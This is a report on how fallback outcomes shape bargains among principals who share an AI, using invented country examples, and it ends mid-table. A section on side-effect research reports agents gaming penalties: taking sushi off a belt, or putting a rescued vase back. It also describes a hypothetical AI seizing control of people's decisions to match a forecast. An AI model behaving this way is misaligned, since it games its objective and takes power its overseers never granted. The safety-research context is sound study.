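# Choosing the Fallback Outcome When Principals of a Shared AI Fail to Agree

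## What a fallback is and how it shapes a bargain

When several people, firms or states share an AI system, they must agree on its goals. This report calls the parties principals and the system a shared AI. If the principals fail to agree, each gets its fallback instead, which might be a weaker system of its own or the world as it already was. In bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the benefits of an agreement, the list of everyone's fallbacks is called the disagreement point.

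A fallback matters as much when talks succeed as when they collapse, because a principal that would do well without an agreement can hold out for more within one. Two groups of principals can therefore bargain over the same AI, with the same goals and skill, and end up with very different systems if their fallbacks differ.

### Two nations and one AI

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. Because their principles differ, the system will have to compromise between them. (Critch also gives a smaller example, a couple whose domestic robot receives conflicting commands.) If the nations cannot agree on how the system should behave, each may obtain its own, which risks an arms race that leaves neither enough time to check that its system is safe.

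Turning this into a bargaining problem requires utilities, which are numerical scores for outcomes. Between two gambles, a principal prefers the one with the higher average score. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Adding a constant to all of a nation's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves its preferences unchanged. This causes trouble when a designer has to enter a fallback into a computer.

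In Critch's model, the nations choose between policies. A policy is a complete rule for what the AI does after each possible series of observations. Every policy gives each nation some expected utility, so it can be drawn as a point on a graph with one nation's utility on each axis. Together, the available policies fill out a region that is convex, meaning it has no dents, because the AI can also randomise. Before it does anything else, it can draw a random number and permanently follow one policy with probability p and another otherwise. By varying p, it can reach any point on the straight line between the two.

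The upper-right edge of this region is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that nobody can improve for one nation without a loss to the other. Sensible negotiators should end up somewhere on it. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two nations' expected utilities. (Most of the paper deals with nations that hold different beliefs about the world, in which case the weights have to shift over time. The examples below assume shared beliefs.)

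Pareto efficiency narrows the choice to policies on the frontier, but it doesn't determine which one the parties should pick. An AI that gives all the weight to the first nation and ignores the second is Pareto optimal, as Critch points out, yet no one would expect two nations to agree on it. Critch leaves the parties' alternatives to agreement as an open problem for the framework. A fallback specifies what those alternatives are.

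Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any one party can bring about the fallback by refusing to agree, while every other point on the graph requires all the parties to consent. Each nation therefore holds a veto, and the value of that veto depends on what would happen if the nation used it.

### Two formulas for picking the deal

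The standard way of turning a fallback into a deal comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash singles out one prospect from all the others, the prospect of no cooperation, and measures each party's gain from there. Write x and y for the utilities that the two parties get from a deal, and f and g for their fallbacks. The Nash solution is the deal that makes the product

(x − f) × (y − g)

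as large as possible, among deals that leave neither party below its fallback. With more than two parties, multiply everyone's gains together.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. The fallback is that each keeps what he has. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Under the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap or lottery over swaps gives a higher product. The two utilities are on separate scales, so Bill's larger number does not mean that he got the better deal.

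Nash justifies the product rule by listing four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showing that only this rule meets them all. The deal should be efficient. If the parties' situations are symmetrical, they should do equally well. Rescaling a party's utilities should not change the deal. And if the parties would pick a certain deal from a large menu, they should still pick it from a smaller menu that contains it, as long as the fallback is the same.

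The condition about menus has drawn the most criticism. Suppose that some deals vanish from the menu, and that they include the very best ones for one party. Nobody was going to pick those deals, but one might still feel that the party's claim has weakened. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, drop the condition and put another in its place. Roughly, if the options expand so that one party could get more at every level the other might demand, the first party should not end up worse off. Their solution looks at the most each party could hope for. Let X be the highest utility that the first party gets from any deal that leaves the other at or above its fallback, and define Y for the second party in the same way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where

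(x − f) / (X − f) = (y − g) / (Y − g),

so that each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Note that the fallback enters this formula twice for each party, once as the place from which to measure gains, and once through the other party's X or Y, because a deal counts towards one side's best hope only if the other side would accept it.

Both formulas appear in work on AI. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis on cooperation among artificial agents, discusses them alongside a third option, maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. This option doesn't use the fallback. Theorists don't usually count it as a bargaining solution, because it can leave someone worse off than they would have been without a deal.

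### Countries A and B

In an invented example, country A has a strong AI industry and country B has a weak one. Together they can build a shared AI that does 100 units of work, and their deal fixes how many units go to each country's goals. Both countries value units linearly, so the ninetieth unit is worth as much to a country as the first. Fallbacks are measured in the same units, so a fallback of 20 means that a country would do as well without a deal as it would with 20 units of the shared AI's work.

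Suppose that A has a fallback of f and B has a fallback of g. The surplus, S, is what agreement adds beyond the two fallbacks together:

S = 100 − f − g.

If A's gain over its fallback is t, then B's gain is the rest of the surplus, S − t. The Nash solution maximises t × (S − t). The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so t is S/2, and each country gets its fallback plus half the surplus. Nash reaches the same result, equal profits, at the end of the 1950 paper for bargainers who can pay each other in money and value it linearly.

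The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer. A can get at most 100 − g, which is everything except B's fallback and a gain of S. B can get at most 100 − f, which is also a gain of S. The solution gives each country the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so each again gains S/2. This example can therefore be used to compare fallbacks without choosing between the two formulas.

Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree, and that, for unspecified reasons, A's fallback is 20 and B's is 0. Agreement then creates a surplus of 80. If they split it equally, each gets 40 more than their fallback, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.

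The fallback has affected B in two ways here, and *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) names both. First, it removes deals from consideration. A can get the equivalent of 20 units by refusing, so it will not accept any split that gives it less. On its own this does B little harm, since all the splits from 20–80 up to 100–0 remain, including an even split.

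The other effect, and the one that changes the deal, is that a party with little to gain from agreeing bargains from a stronger position. The even split would leave A 30 above its fallback and B 50 above, so B has more to lose if the talks fail. The product of these gains is 1,500. Moving ten units from B to A makes both gains 40 and raises the product to 1,600. Under either formula, units move from B to A until the two countries have the same amount at stake.

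Since each country gets its fallback plus half of what remains, one can rewrite A's result as 50 + (f − g)/2. Only the gap between the fallbacks counts. A few more invented pairs make this plain:

| A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

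If A's fallback rises by ten units and B's stays the same, A gets five more units in the final split and B gets five fewer. Raising both fallbacks by ten leaves the split unchanged but shrinks the surplus, so both countries have less to gain from agreeing. In the bottom row there is no surplus, and neither country gains anything by agreeing. If the fallbacks added up to more than 100, no split could give both countries at least their fallback.

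Bargaining weights can also tilt a bargain. Nash assumes that the parties have equal bargaining skill, but both Kıbrıs and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a weighted version of the formula that drops this assumption. It raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying, and the powers add up to one. In the example, a weight of 0.6 for A gives A its fallback plus 60 per cent of the surplus. With both fallbacks at zero, A gets 60 units and B gets 40, the same split that equal weights give when A has a fallback of 20. If the shared AI turned out to be worth 200 units and the fallbacks didn't change, the weights would still give A 60 per cent, or 120 units, but a fallback of 20 with equal weights would give it 110, or 55 per cent. A fixed fallback therefore has less effect on the percentage split as the total grows, while the effect of a weight doesn't shrink. A negotiator who expects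 the shared AI to be far more valuable than anything available without it should probably worry more about the weights, at least if the fallbacks are fixed.

The half-surplus rule also depends on linear values. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a case where one party values its share linearly and the other is risk averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Both fallbacks are zero. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral party two thirds of the total, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.618. Kıbrıs finds the same Nash split in a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff: the candidate settles for a tariff of one third where a risk-neutral candidate would have got one half. A party that is nervous about ending up with nothing pays for its nerves under both formulas, and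 pays more under Nash's. (Garrido-Merchán puts the difference down to Kalai and Smorodinsky giving up invariance to the scale of utilities. That seems to be a slip, since a fraction of a maximum gain has no units, and the definition in the same work has them replacing only the condition about menus.)

If country B in the running example is the risk-averse party and the fallbacks are still 20 and 0, the Nash solution gives A about 73 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 69. Both gave A 60 when B valued units linearly. Real states may well be risk averse about something as large as control of an advanced AI, so the half-surplus rule is best used to compare fallbacks and is a poor forecast of what any actual pair of countries would sign.

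### Predicted and stipulated fallbacks

So far the fallbacks of A and B have just been numbers. Where would such numbers come from?

Some fallbacks are predictions of what would happen without an agreement. In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, for example, if the talks fail, the candidate country keeps its present tariff and does not join the Union. People can use evidence to argue about whether such a prediction is right. Two nations discussing a shared AI can also try to predict their fallback, but this is much harder because it depends on what each could build without the other and what they would do to each other in the meantime.

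At other times, whoever designs the procedure stipulates the number. A stipulated fallback doesn't describe anything, so no observation could show it to be false. It can still be unfair or unwise, and the principals can reject it.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining rule. On the first, which Kıbrıs attributes to Nash, the rule describes what bargainers will do, and one judges it by how well it fits real negotiations. On the second, the rule prescribes an outcome, much as an arbitrator would, and one judges it by whether it helps the parties reach desirable agreements. A descriptive rule needs a fallback that predicts what will happen if the parties fail to agree, while an arbitrator may use that prediction or a different fallback, such as equal shares.

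Mixing the two up causes different problems depending on the direction of the mistake. Suppose the designer stipulates zero for both countries, so that the procedure returns 50–50, when A would really get 60 without a deal. A walks out and the shared AI never exists, though A's exit at least reveals the mistake. Now suppose the designer stipulates 20 for A when the truth is zero for both. The procedure returns 60–40, and B accepts because 40 is still far better than nothing. The mistake has moved ten units from B to A, and it might never be noticed because neither country leaves. If the designer instead stipulates 70 and 50, the procedure finds no acceptable split, even though many splits would really have been better for both countries than no deal.

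When a bargaining procedure runs inside an AI, the designer must stipulate the fallback. Suppose a system holds a utility function for each principal, computes the Nash solution over its possible policies, and acts on the result. The principals aren't negotiating, so there are no talks to break down, and the calculation gives an answer whenever one exists. The designer could program the system to shut down in some circumstances, but that would also be a stipulation.

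Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face this problem in a purer form. They consider a person who must act while unsure which moral theory is true, and they model the decision as a bargain between the theories, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. They admit that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is "not obviously any empirical fact of the matter" about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They must therefore select a fallback that makes the whole approach give satisfactory answers. They suggest several, including doing nothing, a lottery over which theory gets to decide, and a point calculated from the worst available option according to each theory.

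If a designer uses that method and picks the fallback because the resulting deals look right, the fallback can't also be the reason they are right. The designer's sense of fairness has already sorted the good deals from the bad ones, and the fallback only records the result. This may be tolerable for a philosopher who wants a theory that fits considered judgements across many cases. It is less tolerable for two states, because A's sense of what looks right is likely to favour A, and B knows this.

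The comparison with moral theories is also limited because principals are real and can refuse. Before the two nations switch on their shared AI, there is a fact, however hard to discover, about what each would do if the other backed out. A designer could estimate this and use the estimate as the fallback. The fallback would still be stipulated, but the argument for basing it on a prediction is that the nations would be less likely to get a deal they would reject. Once the AI is running and the nations have come to depend on it, however, what each could do alone will have changed. Someone then has to decide whether the procedure keeps the old estimate or uses a new one, and no fact about the world settles that choice.

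A designer can also stipulate a fallback without noticing. Garrido-Merchán describes the fallback as something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". As Baumann notes, theorists commonly rescale utilities so that the disagreement point sits at zero, which is harmless as long as they first subtract each principal's actual fallback utility. A programmer who skips the subtraction and multiplies the principals' scores together has implicitly set the fallback at zero on whatever scale the scores happen to use.

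In the invented example, suppose that B's score is the number of units it receives, and A's score is the number of units it receives plus 30, because A's engineers started counting from a different place. This offset doesn't change A's preferences. But if the procedure multiplies the raw scores, it maximises (x + 30) × (100 − x), where x is A's share. The maximum is at x = 35, so A gets 35 units and B gets 65. The result is the same as if A would be 30 units worse off without a deal than with a deal that gave it nothing.

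## The world as it stood before the AI

The most obvious fallback is the world as it stood before the shared AI. If the principals fail to agree, each keeps what it held then, and nobody has to guess what rival AI projects would have achieved or whether they would have ended in war.

Suppose the shared AI would take over data centres, money and staff that now do work worth 10 units for country A and 6 for country B. The surplus is 100 − 10 − 6 = 84. Each country gets 42 on top of what it gave up, so A ends up with 52 units and B with 48. Anything a country keeps with or without a deal, such as its coastline, is worth the same either way and cancels out, at least when countries value things linearly.

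B contributes three eighths of the resources but gets nearly half of the result, because the surplus is so much larger than what either country started with.

### A thousand times the resources

In *Paretotopian goal alignment*, Drexler (2024) bases a wider argument on the size of the surplus. He begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong motive to take most of it. If AI multiplies the stock by a thousand, almost any share would leave a party far better off than today, so the parties have much less to fight about.

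The argument relies on logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. One more unit is worth as much to someone who has one as another 500 are to someone who has 500. Take two parties that start with half a unit each, and score an outcome by the natural logarithm of how many times its starting holdings a party ends up with. A party that ends where it began scores zero. Drexler's two cases then look like this:

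| Share of the new total | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.2 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 7.5 |

If the total grows by half, a party that gets 10 per cent of it holds 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same share is 100 units, 200 times what it had. That increase is worth 5.3 to the party, while going from 10 to 90 per cent adds only 2.2.

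Greed is also risky because a party that tries to take nearly everything creates a conflict it could have avoided, as Drexler (2018) pointed out in an earlier talk. Suppose a party can have half of the future total for certain, or try for 90 per cent and fall back to today's holdings if the attempt fails. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent when the total grows a thousandfold, or above 41 per cent when it grows by half. Both thresholds are higher if a failed attempt could end in global destruction, which Drexler counts among the possible harms.

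Drexler uses "Paretotopia" for the region where every party gains hugely relative to the present. He doesn't choose a bargaining formula, but he measures gains from the same point as this fallback.

A note to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* questions the logarithmic utility function used there. The function treats a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people would care far more about the first. How much an outcome seems to be worth therefore depends on people's circumstances when they judge it. This is a problem for the formula but supports the conclusion, since people in today's world would see even less difference between half and 90 per cent than the table gives.

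But this helps only if the parties decide once, with the whole expansion in view. Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions is not the same as one large one. Seventeen rounds of 50 per cent growth multiply the total by about a thousand, and in each round the parties face the temptations in the table's middle column. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, because unless the parties can bind themselves at the start, growth that arrives in rounds may do little to calm them.

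Some goals also don't fit a logarithm. To a party with linear values, like countries A and B, 90 per cent of the total is worth 1.8 times as much as half of it, and in the thousandfold case the same gamble is worth taking at a success rate of 56 per cent. Other goals depend on what others have. Drexler thinks that growth softens competition for status, because the same ratios of wealth become compatible with high living standards for all. In his talk's example, the billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and states have plenty of that desire, much of it from fear. Drexler answers that defence can be made secure even between very unequal parties, but he leaves the demonstration for elsewhere.

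### Growth from an unequal start

The parties may start unequal. If one holds 0.9 units and the other 0.1, and they have 1,000 units to divide, the Nash solution with logarithmic utility gives the richer party about 565 and the poorer about 435. Growth reduces the ratio between them from 9:1 to about 1.3:1 but doesn't remove the inequality.

The Nash product is highest when the richer party gets 565 units and the poorer gets 435. At an even split, the poorer party would have gained 8.5 on the logarithmic scale and the richer only 6.3. One more unit would then add the same small amount to either party's utility, but that amount is a larger proportion of the richer party's gain, so moving units to the richer party from there raises the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is closer to even, giving the richer party about 547 units and the poorer about 453. The inequality shrinks slowly as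 the total grows. With a million units to divide, the richer party still gets 53.6 per cent.

With linear utility, the richer party would get 500.4 units and the poorer 499.6. So the assumption of diminishing marginal utility, which lowers the stakes in the contest over shares, also lets an old advantage survive a thousandfold expansion.

This dilution comes from a bargain that either side can refuse, covering the whole new total. By contrast, Ammann (2026), in *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a joint essay with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, expects ordinary trade to bring each party gains in proportion to what it started with. If Alice has two units, Bob has one and everything doubles every year, Alice always has twice as much as Bob. Ammann suggests that this may be tolerable, since Bob gets whatever Alice gets, a year later.

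Even that may be optimistic. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predict that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end. One reason is that large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones. They cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, with larger endowments earning higher returns. A poorer principal that expects inequality to grow this way has good reason to want an early, explicit bargain over the shared AI.

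### Which status quo?

The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) studied the use of force in territorial disputes and found that the status quo can't simply be looked up. The phrase means only "the existing situation", which the disputants can interpret in many ways. BIICL proposes looking at who administers the territory and which state first tried to change this by force. Lines of control, buffer zones and armistice lines all serve as evidence.

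One state can control territory to which another holds legal title. Ethiopia controlled the border area of Badme, Eritrea claimed it, and Eritrea sent in troops to take it. A boundary commission awarded Badme to Eritrea, but a claims commission found that even a valid title did not excuse using force against the state that administered the area.

Principals bargaining over an AI would face the same question about whose law decides who holds what. Suppose that 2 of A's 10 units come from a data centre in a province that B claims. If the data centre counts as B's, each side holds 8 units and the final split is 50–50 instead of 52–48, so the dispute over 2 units of present holdings shifts 2 units of the final deal. Under this fallback, A also gains more by seizing units before the talks than by building them. A unit that A builds raises its final share by only half a unit, but a unit taken from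 B raises A's share by a full unit because it both raises A's fallback and lowers B's.

A fixed date removes some of that incentive. Courts and arbitrators in territorial disputes use a "critical date". *On the Critical Date Factor in International Law* explains that acts after this date can't change the situation before it, unless they are a normal continuation of what was already going on. By that standard, computers A added after the date at its usual pace would count, but a sudden surge would not. But the date has to come early enough. BIICL warns that frequent, regular armed incursions can create a new status quo.

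The principals can borrow only so much from this body of law. It protects the existing situation while a dispute is pending, without recognising that situation as lawful, and a later settlement decides who owns the land. A deal about a shared AI's goals may be the final settlement, so if the principals start from present control to keep the peace, they may never decide who is entitled to that control.

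### "Before AI" in late 2026

By December 2026 no recent date comes before AI in any general sense. Ammann places one turning point in 2024, when new training methods produced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Ammann expected coding agents, which write and run software, to bring about another that would become measurable towards the end of 2026. Someone who wants a baseline free of AI has to choose which AI to exclude, and the choice affects the deal. In invented figures:

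| Date of the status quo | A holds | B holds | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 7 | 7 | 50 | 50 |
| December 2026 | 10 | 6 | 52 | 48 |
| Eve of the shared AI, after A has rushed to build | 20 | 6 | 57 | 43 |

B will want the fallback to be the world as it stood at the start of 2024. A will reply that it has built its lead lawfully since then, and that a fallback that ignores this lead would make it bargain as if it were poorer than it is. An earlier date wouldn't end the argument, because firms were earning money from machine learning long before 2024, and the records get worse the further back one goes.

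The most workable reading is probably "before this particular AI", with the date set when the principals agree to open talks. This reading excludes the third row but still includes A's head start and everything A gained from earlier systems. The head start could matter for a very long time. In Patel's summary of the essay with Trammell, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies.

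The holdings are also hard to value on the chosen date, because the market price of an AI company includes the profits that investors expect from future systems, perhaps including the system under negotiation. If A values its AI companies at market price, it counts part of the surplus as its own before the bargaining begins. The principals would need a valuation that excludes those expectations, which no market provides.

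### Holdings gained by wrongdoing

Now suppose that A has been blockading B, and that any agreement would end the blockade. B would be 20 units better off under a deal that lifted the blockade and gave it none of the shared AI's work, so its fallback is −20. With A's fallback still at 10, the surplus is 110, and A gets 65 units to B's 35. Without the blockade, A would have got 52, so the blockade has gained it 13 units even though the bargain is over the AI's work.

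Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, would refuse to start from the world as it stood before the AI. He holds that the starting position of a bargain must exclude every advantage that one party gained by making another worse off, a condition he calls the proviso. The reason, according to Lehning's study of Gauthier's reasoning, *Right Constraints?*, is that bargaining is likely to carry unfairness in the starting position through to the outcome.

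The proviso is easy to apply to an ongoing blockade but much harder to apply to old wrongs. When India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, it argued that Portugal had occupied the territory illegally for more than 450 years and that force could remedy the wrong. Two countries that tried to correct their holdings for every past wrong might never get to discussing the AI. A cut-off date would avoid this, but it would mean treating whatever happened before that date as legitimate.

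### Why start from today at all?

The economist James Buchanan gave the best-known defence of starting from the status quo. "We start from here, from where we are," writes Buchanan (1975) in *The Limits of Liberty*, and not from an idealised world of people with a different history. In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he argues that only the present set of rights can be enforced, because no other set exists, and that people need the expectations they form around it in order to plan. He denies that this amounts to approval, and says that almost everyone would privately prefer some other arrangement.

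Using the world before the AI as the fallback has considerable practical advantages for a shared AI. An auditor can count existing data centres and money, but not the output of an AI that a country never built. The people who must approve the deal already know what today is like. Neither formula puts a principal below its fallback, so no principal ends up worse off than it was on the chosen date.

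That last promise is weaker than it sounds because the formulas use expected utility, so a principal can be better off on average and still lose badly if the AI turns out poorly. Drexler also warns that deep disruption seems inevitable in every future with great technological capability, and his resource model doesn't account for it. A country could have hundreds of times its current resources and still reasonably prefer the world as it was before.

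But this fallback favors whichever principal is already better off. In the running example A gets only 2 units more than an even split would give it, but the advantage is larger when the other principal is desperate. Gauthier's proviso protects B from the blockade. It would not apply if a drought had done B the same harm and the deal would relieve it, because nobody would have taken advantage of anyone. B's fallback would stay at −20, and B would accept 35 units, or much less if A pressed. A desperate principal gains so much from any agreement that it can't credibly refuse a poor one. Whether a designer should build that weakness into an AI's goals is a moral question, which the accuracy of the −20 doesn't settle.

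The other principals may also stop respecting today's holdings. Buchanan gives an example of two people who would get 10 and 2 units in anarchy. They agree to disarm, which saves each of them 5 units of effort and leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, the stronger one comes to believe that a return to anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. They still hold 15 and 7, but the stronger one may willingly move to 13 and 9 for security. Present holdings protect a principal only while the others would let it keep them, and the balance of strength keeps shifting whether or not anyone builds the shared AI.

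## The world that would have followed without the AI

A snapshot records what each country held on a chosen date. A forecast estimates what each would have gone on to have if nobody had built the shared AI, and it can reverse the answer about who is ahead. In December 2026 country A holds 10 units and country B holds 6, which gave A 52 units of the shared AI's work and B 48. Now suppose that B has a young population and a fast-growing economy, while A has almost stopped growing. Without the AI, A would reach 12 units and B would reach 14. The surplus falls from 84 to 74, and an equal split of it leaves A with 49 units to B's 51. (These figures, like all the others for A and B, are invented.)

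The case for the forecast is that it counts what a country gives up by agreeing. Most of B's growth would have happened without the AI. Under a snapshot, that growth counts as part of what the AI adds, so A gets a share of it. Drexler's gains over today need the same correction. If an economy would have grown tenfold without the AI, a thousandfold expansion is only a hundredfold gain over the forecast.

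A forecast needs an end date, though, just as a snapshot needs a start date. If B overtakes A only after twenty years, a five-year forecast might put A at 11 and B at 9, and A would get 51 units, so A will presumably argue for five years.

### Rising, declining and contented principals

Here are four versions of what would happen to the two countries without the AI:

| Without the AI | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
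|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep what they hold now | 10 | 6 | 52 | 48 |
| B grows quickly | 12 | 14 | 49 | 51 |
| An epidemic strikes B | 12 | 2 | 55 | 45 |
| B is content without AI | 12 | 40 | 36 | 64 |

In the third row, the shared AI could have prevented the epidemic. B needs the AI more than in the second row but gets six units less of its work. A snapshot taken before the epidemic would have protected B from this loss. The problem would be worse if the principals were individual people. The forecast for someone with an incurable disease is an early death. Almost any deal that led to a cure would be better than that, so the sick and the old would bargain from the weakest position.

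The last row is odder, because the country with the least need of the AI directs most of what it does. B's fallback there is 40, which means B likes its way of life so much that it would need 40 units of the AI's work under a deal to be as well off as if everyone left it alone. The deal then gives it 64 units. One can defend this as compensation for a change that B never asked for. But B can easily exaggerate its contentment, because A can inspect B's data centres but not how happy B would have been without more of them. Each unit B adds to its claimed contentment gains it half a unit in the deal.

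A declining country also loses the guarantee that made the snapshot attractive, that nobody ends up worse off than on the chosen date. If A would shrink from 10 units to 3 without the AI, a deal that gave it 4 would still count as an improvement over the fallback. An even division of a surplus as large as the one here would leave A with far more than 4, but a small surplus divided among several rising powers could leave it with about that little.

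### Comparing an AI's actions with inaction

Safety researchers ran into the difference between snapshots and forecasts while working on another problem, how to stop an AI from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. One approach is to subtract a penalty from the AI's reward for changing the world, which requires an answer to "changed compared with what?" Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

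r − β × d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. They compare three baselines by training simple agents in tiny simulated worlds made of squares on a grid.

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works as long as nothing but the agent changes the world. In one test, the agent has to walk to a goal while a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But eating the sushi is irreversible, and under two of the three ways of measuring d, the agent took it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An AI that preserved the balance between A and B as it stood in December 2026 would similarly have an incentive to hold back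 B's growth.

The inaction baseline is a forecast of where the world would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. It stopped the agent from interfering with the customer, who eats the sushi in the forecast too. But it created a new problem in a second test, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that will otherwise fall off the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the forecast, so an agent that has rescued it keeps being penalized because the vase is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, though some versions that ignored reversible changes avoided this. The equivalent for country B would be an AI that cures the epidemic, as instructed, and then lets the patients die of something else to bring the death toll back to the forecast.

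Stepwise inaction, the third baseline, compares the present at every step with how things would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and has no reason to move it back. On its own, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what would follow from both states if the agent did nothing more, and comparing the two futures. With this baseline and a measure of d that distinguishes small damage from large, the agent avoided the bad behaviours they tested for. They point out one remaining problem. If an AI driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the AI would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which would have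 been wrecked anyway.

The car problem applies to a bargaining fallback, but the vase problem doesn't, because the deal is meant to move the shared AI away from the fallback and nobody penalizes it for doing so. Suppose the principals recalculate their fallbacks every few years by asking what would happen if the AI stopped today. After ten years, B has closed most of its own hospitals and power stations because the AI runs better ones, while A has kept its old ones in reserve. If the AI stopped, A would have 5 units and B would be at −15. The surplus is then 110 units, and a new bargain would give A 60 units and B 40. B gets 11 units less than under the first deal, only because it relied on that deal.

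"Doing nothing" can also mean either that the AI is switched on but takes no action, or that nobody ever turns it on. Krakovna and colleagues use the first definition and contrast it with the second, which Armstrong and Levinstein used earlier. The difference hardly matters for a small agent in a grid, but it might matter a lot for a shared AI that has absorbed both countries' data centres and staff, because an idle AI still ties those resources up. If the forecast counted only those resources, an idle AI would leave both countries with a fallback of zero, and the split would be even.

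### Staying close to the path without AI

*A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) applies the forecast to far more powerful systems. It proposes keeping a very capable AI in a sealed environment and taking from it only plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, each with a mathematical proof that the plan meets a safety specification. The easiest plan to find might still involve seizing far more control than the task needs, so a plan's score should fall as the world diverges from the path it would have followed if no powerful AI had acted.

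He also warns that an AI that loses points whenever the world departs from the forecast can reduce its losses by making the forecast come true. It would take control of things unrelated to its task, including people's decisions, to keep them on their predicted course. This is the same as the sushi problem, except that this AI could act on whole countries.

His remedy is to make the AI deeply uncertain about human behaviour. It would assign a range of probabilities, rather than a single one, to each thing people might do, and guard against the worst case. Since it couldn't predict what people would have done without it, steering them towards any one course would risk a large divergence from that, so the best way to limit the worst case would be to leave them alone.

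Whether this works depends on how one measures divergence, which the list doesn't define. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asks how any measure could forbid the AI to spread propaganda but still allow it to do its job, when everything it does will have unpredictable knock-on effects. The question seems fair, because a power station changes millions of lives in ways nobody can trace. A strict measure would rule out building it, while a loose one might allow a good deal of persuasion.

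Davidad uses the world without the AI only to restrain the AI. He picks a different fallback, the equal-chance one, for dividing the benefits among the principals. So a designer can want an AI that stays close to the forecast of the world without it and still think that forecast is an unfair starting point for bargaining.

Another way to make an AI cautious is to track what it remains able to do. Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility, one of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues test. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve each of a set of possible goals, compared with doing nothing. If that set includes the principals' own goals, the shared AI will be conservative, avoiding actions that would leave it less able to serve A or B later.

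This matters because principals renegotiate. If A's goals have slightly more weight in the first deal, an ordinary AI may convert every factory to serve A, leaving B little to bargain over in the next round. A conservative AI would keep the factories adaptable, and in simple cases would wait until the principals gave it new instructions. But an AI that is able to serve B won't necessarily do so when B asks, and it might prevent B's other systems from doing the job instead. Waiting also favors some principals over others, because the world meanwhile continues roughly as it would have without the AI. That suits a growing or contented B much better than it suits a country in the middle of an epidemic.

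### Agreeing before or after the facts are known

Nobody can be certain what B's economy would have produced in 2046. Suppose both countries accept that B's fallback is equally likely to be 8 or 20, and that A's is 12. They could settle now, using B's average fallback of 14, or wait until they know.

If they wait, A gets 52 units in the first case and 46 in the second. The average is 49, which is also what A gets if they settle now. With linear values, then, neither country loses on average by settling early.

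Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, study the general choice between settling at once and waiting for the uncertainty to clear. They use a condition called disagreement point concavity. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, describe it as requiring that every party like settling at once, on the basis of expected payoffs, at least as much as waiting, so a rule that meets the condition gives nobody a reason to stall.

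The Nash solution doesn't always meet it. Suppose B is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its units, and an epidemic may or may not come, making B's fallback equally likely to be 0 or 36 units. B's fallback utility is then either 0 or 6, with an average of 3. A is risk-neutral, and its fallback is still 12. The table compares the Nash solution with a proportional solution, which fixes the ratio between the parties' gains in utility, here at ten for A to one for B. Since waiting is a gamble for B, the table shows B's value for waiting as the guaranteed number of units that B would like equally well.

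| | A if they wait | A if they settle now | B if they wait | B if they settle now |
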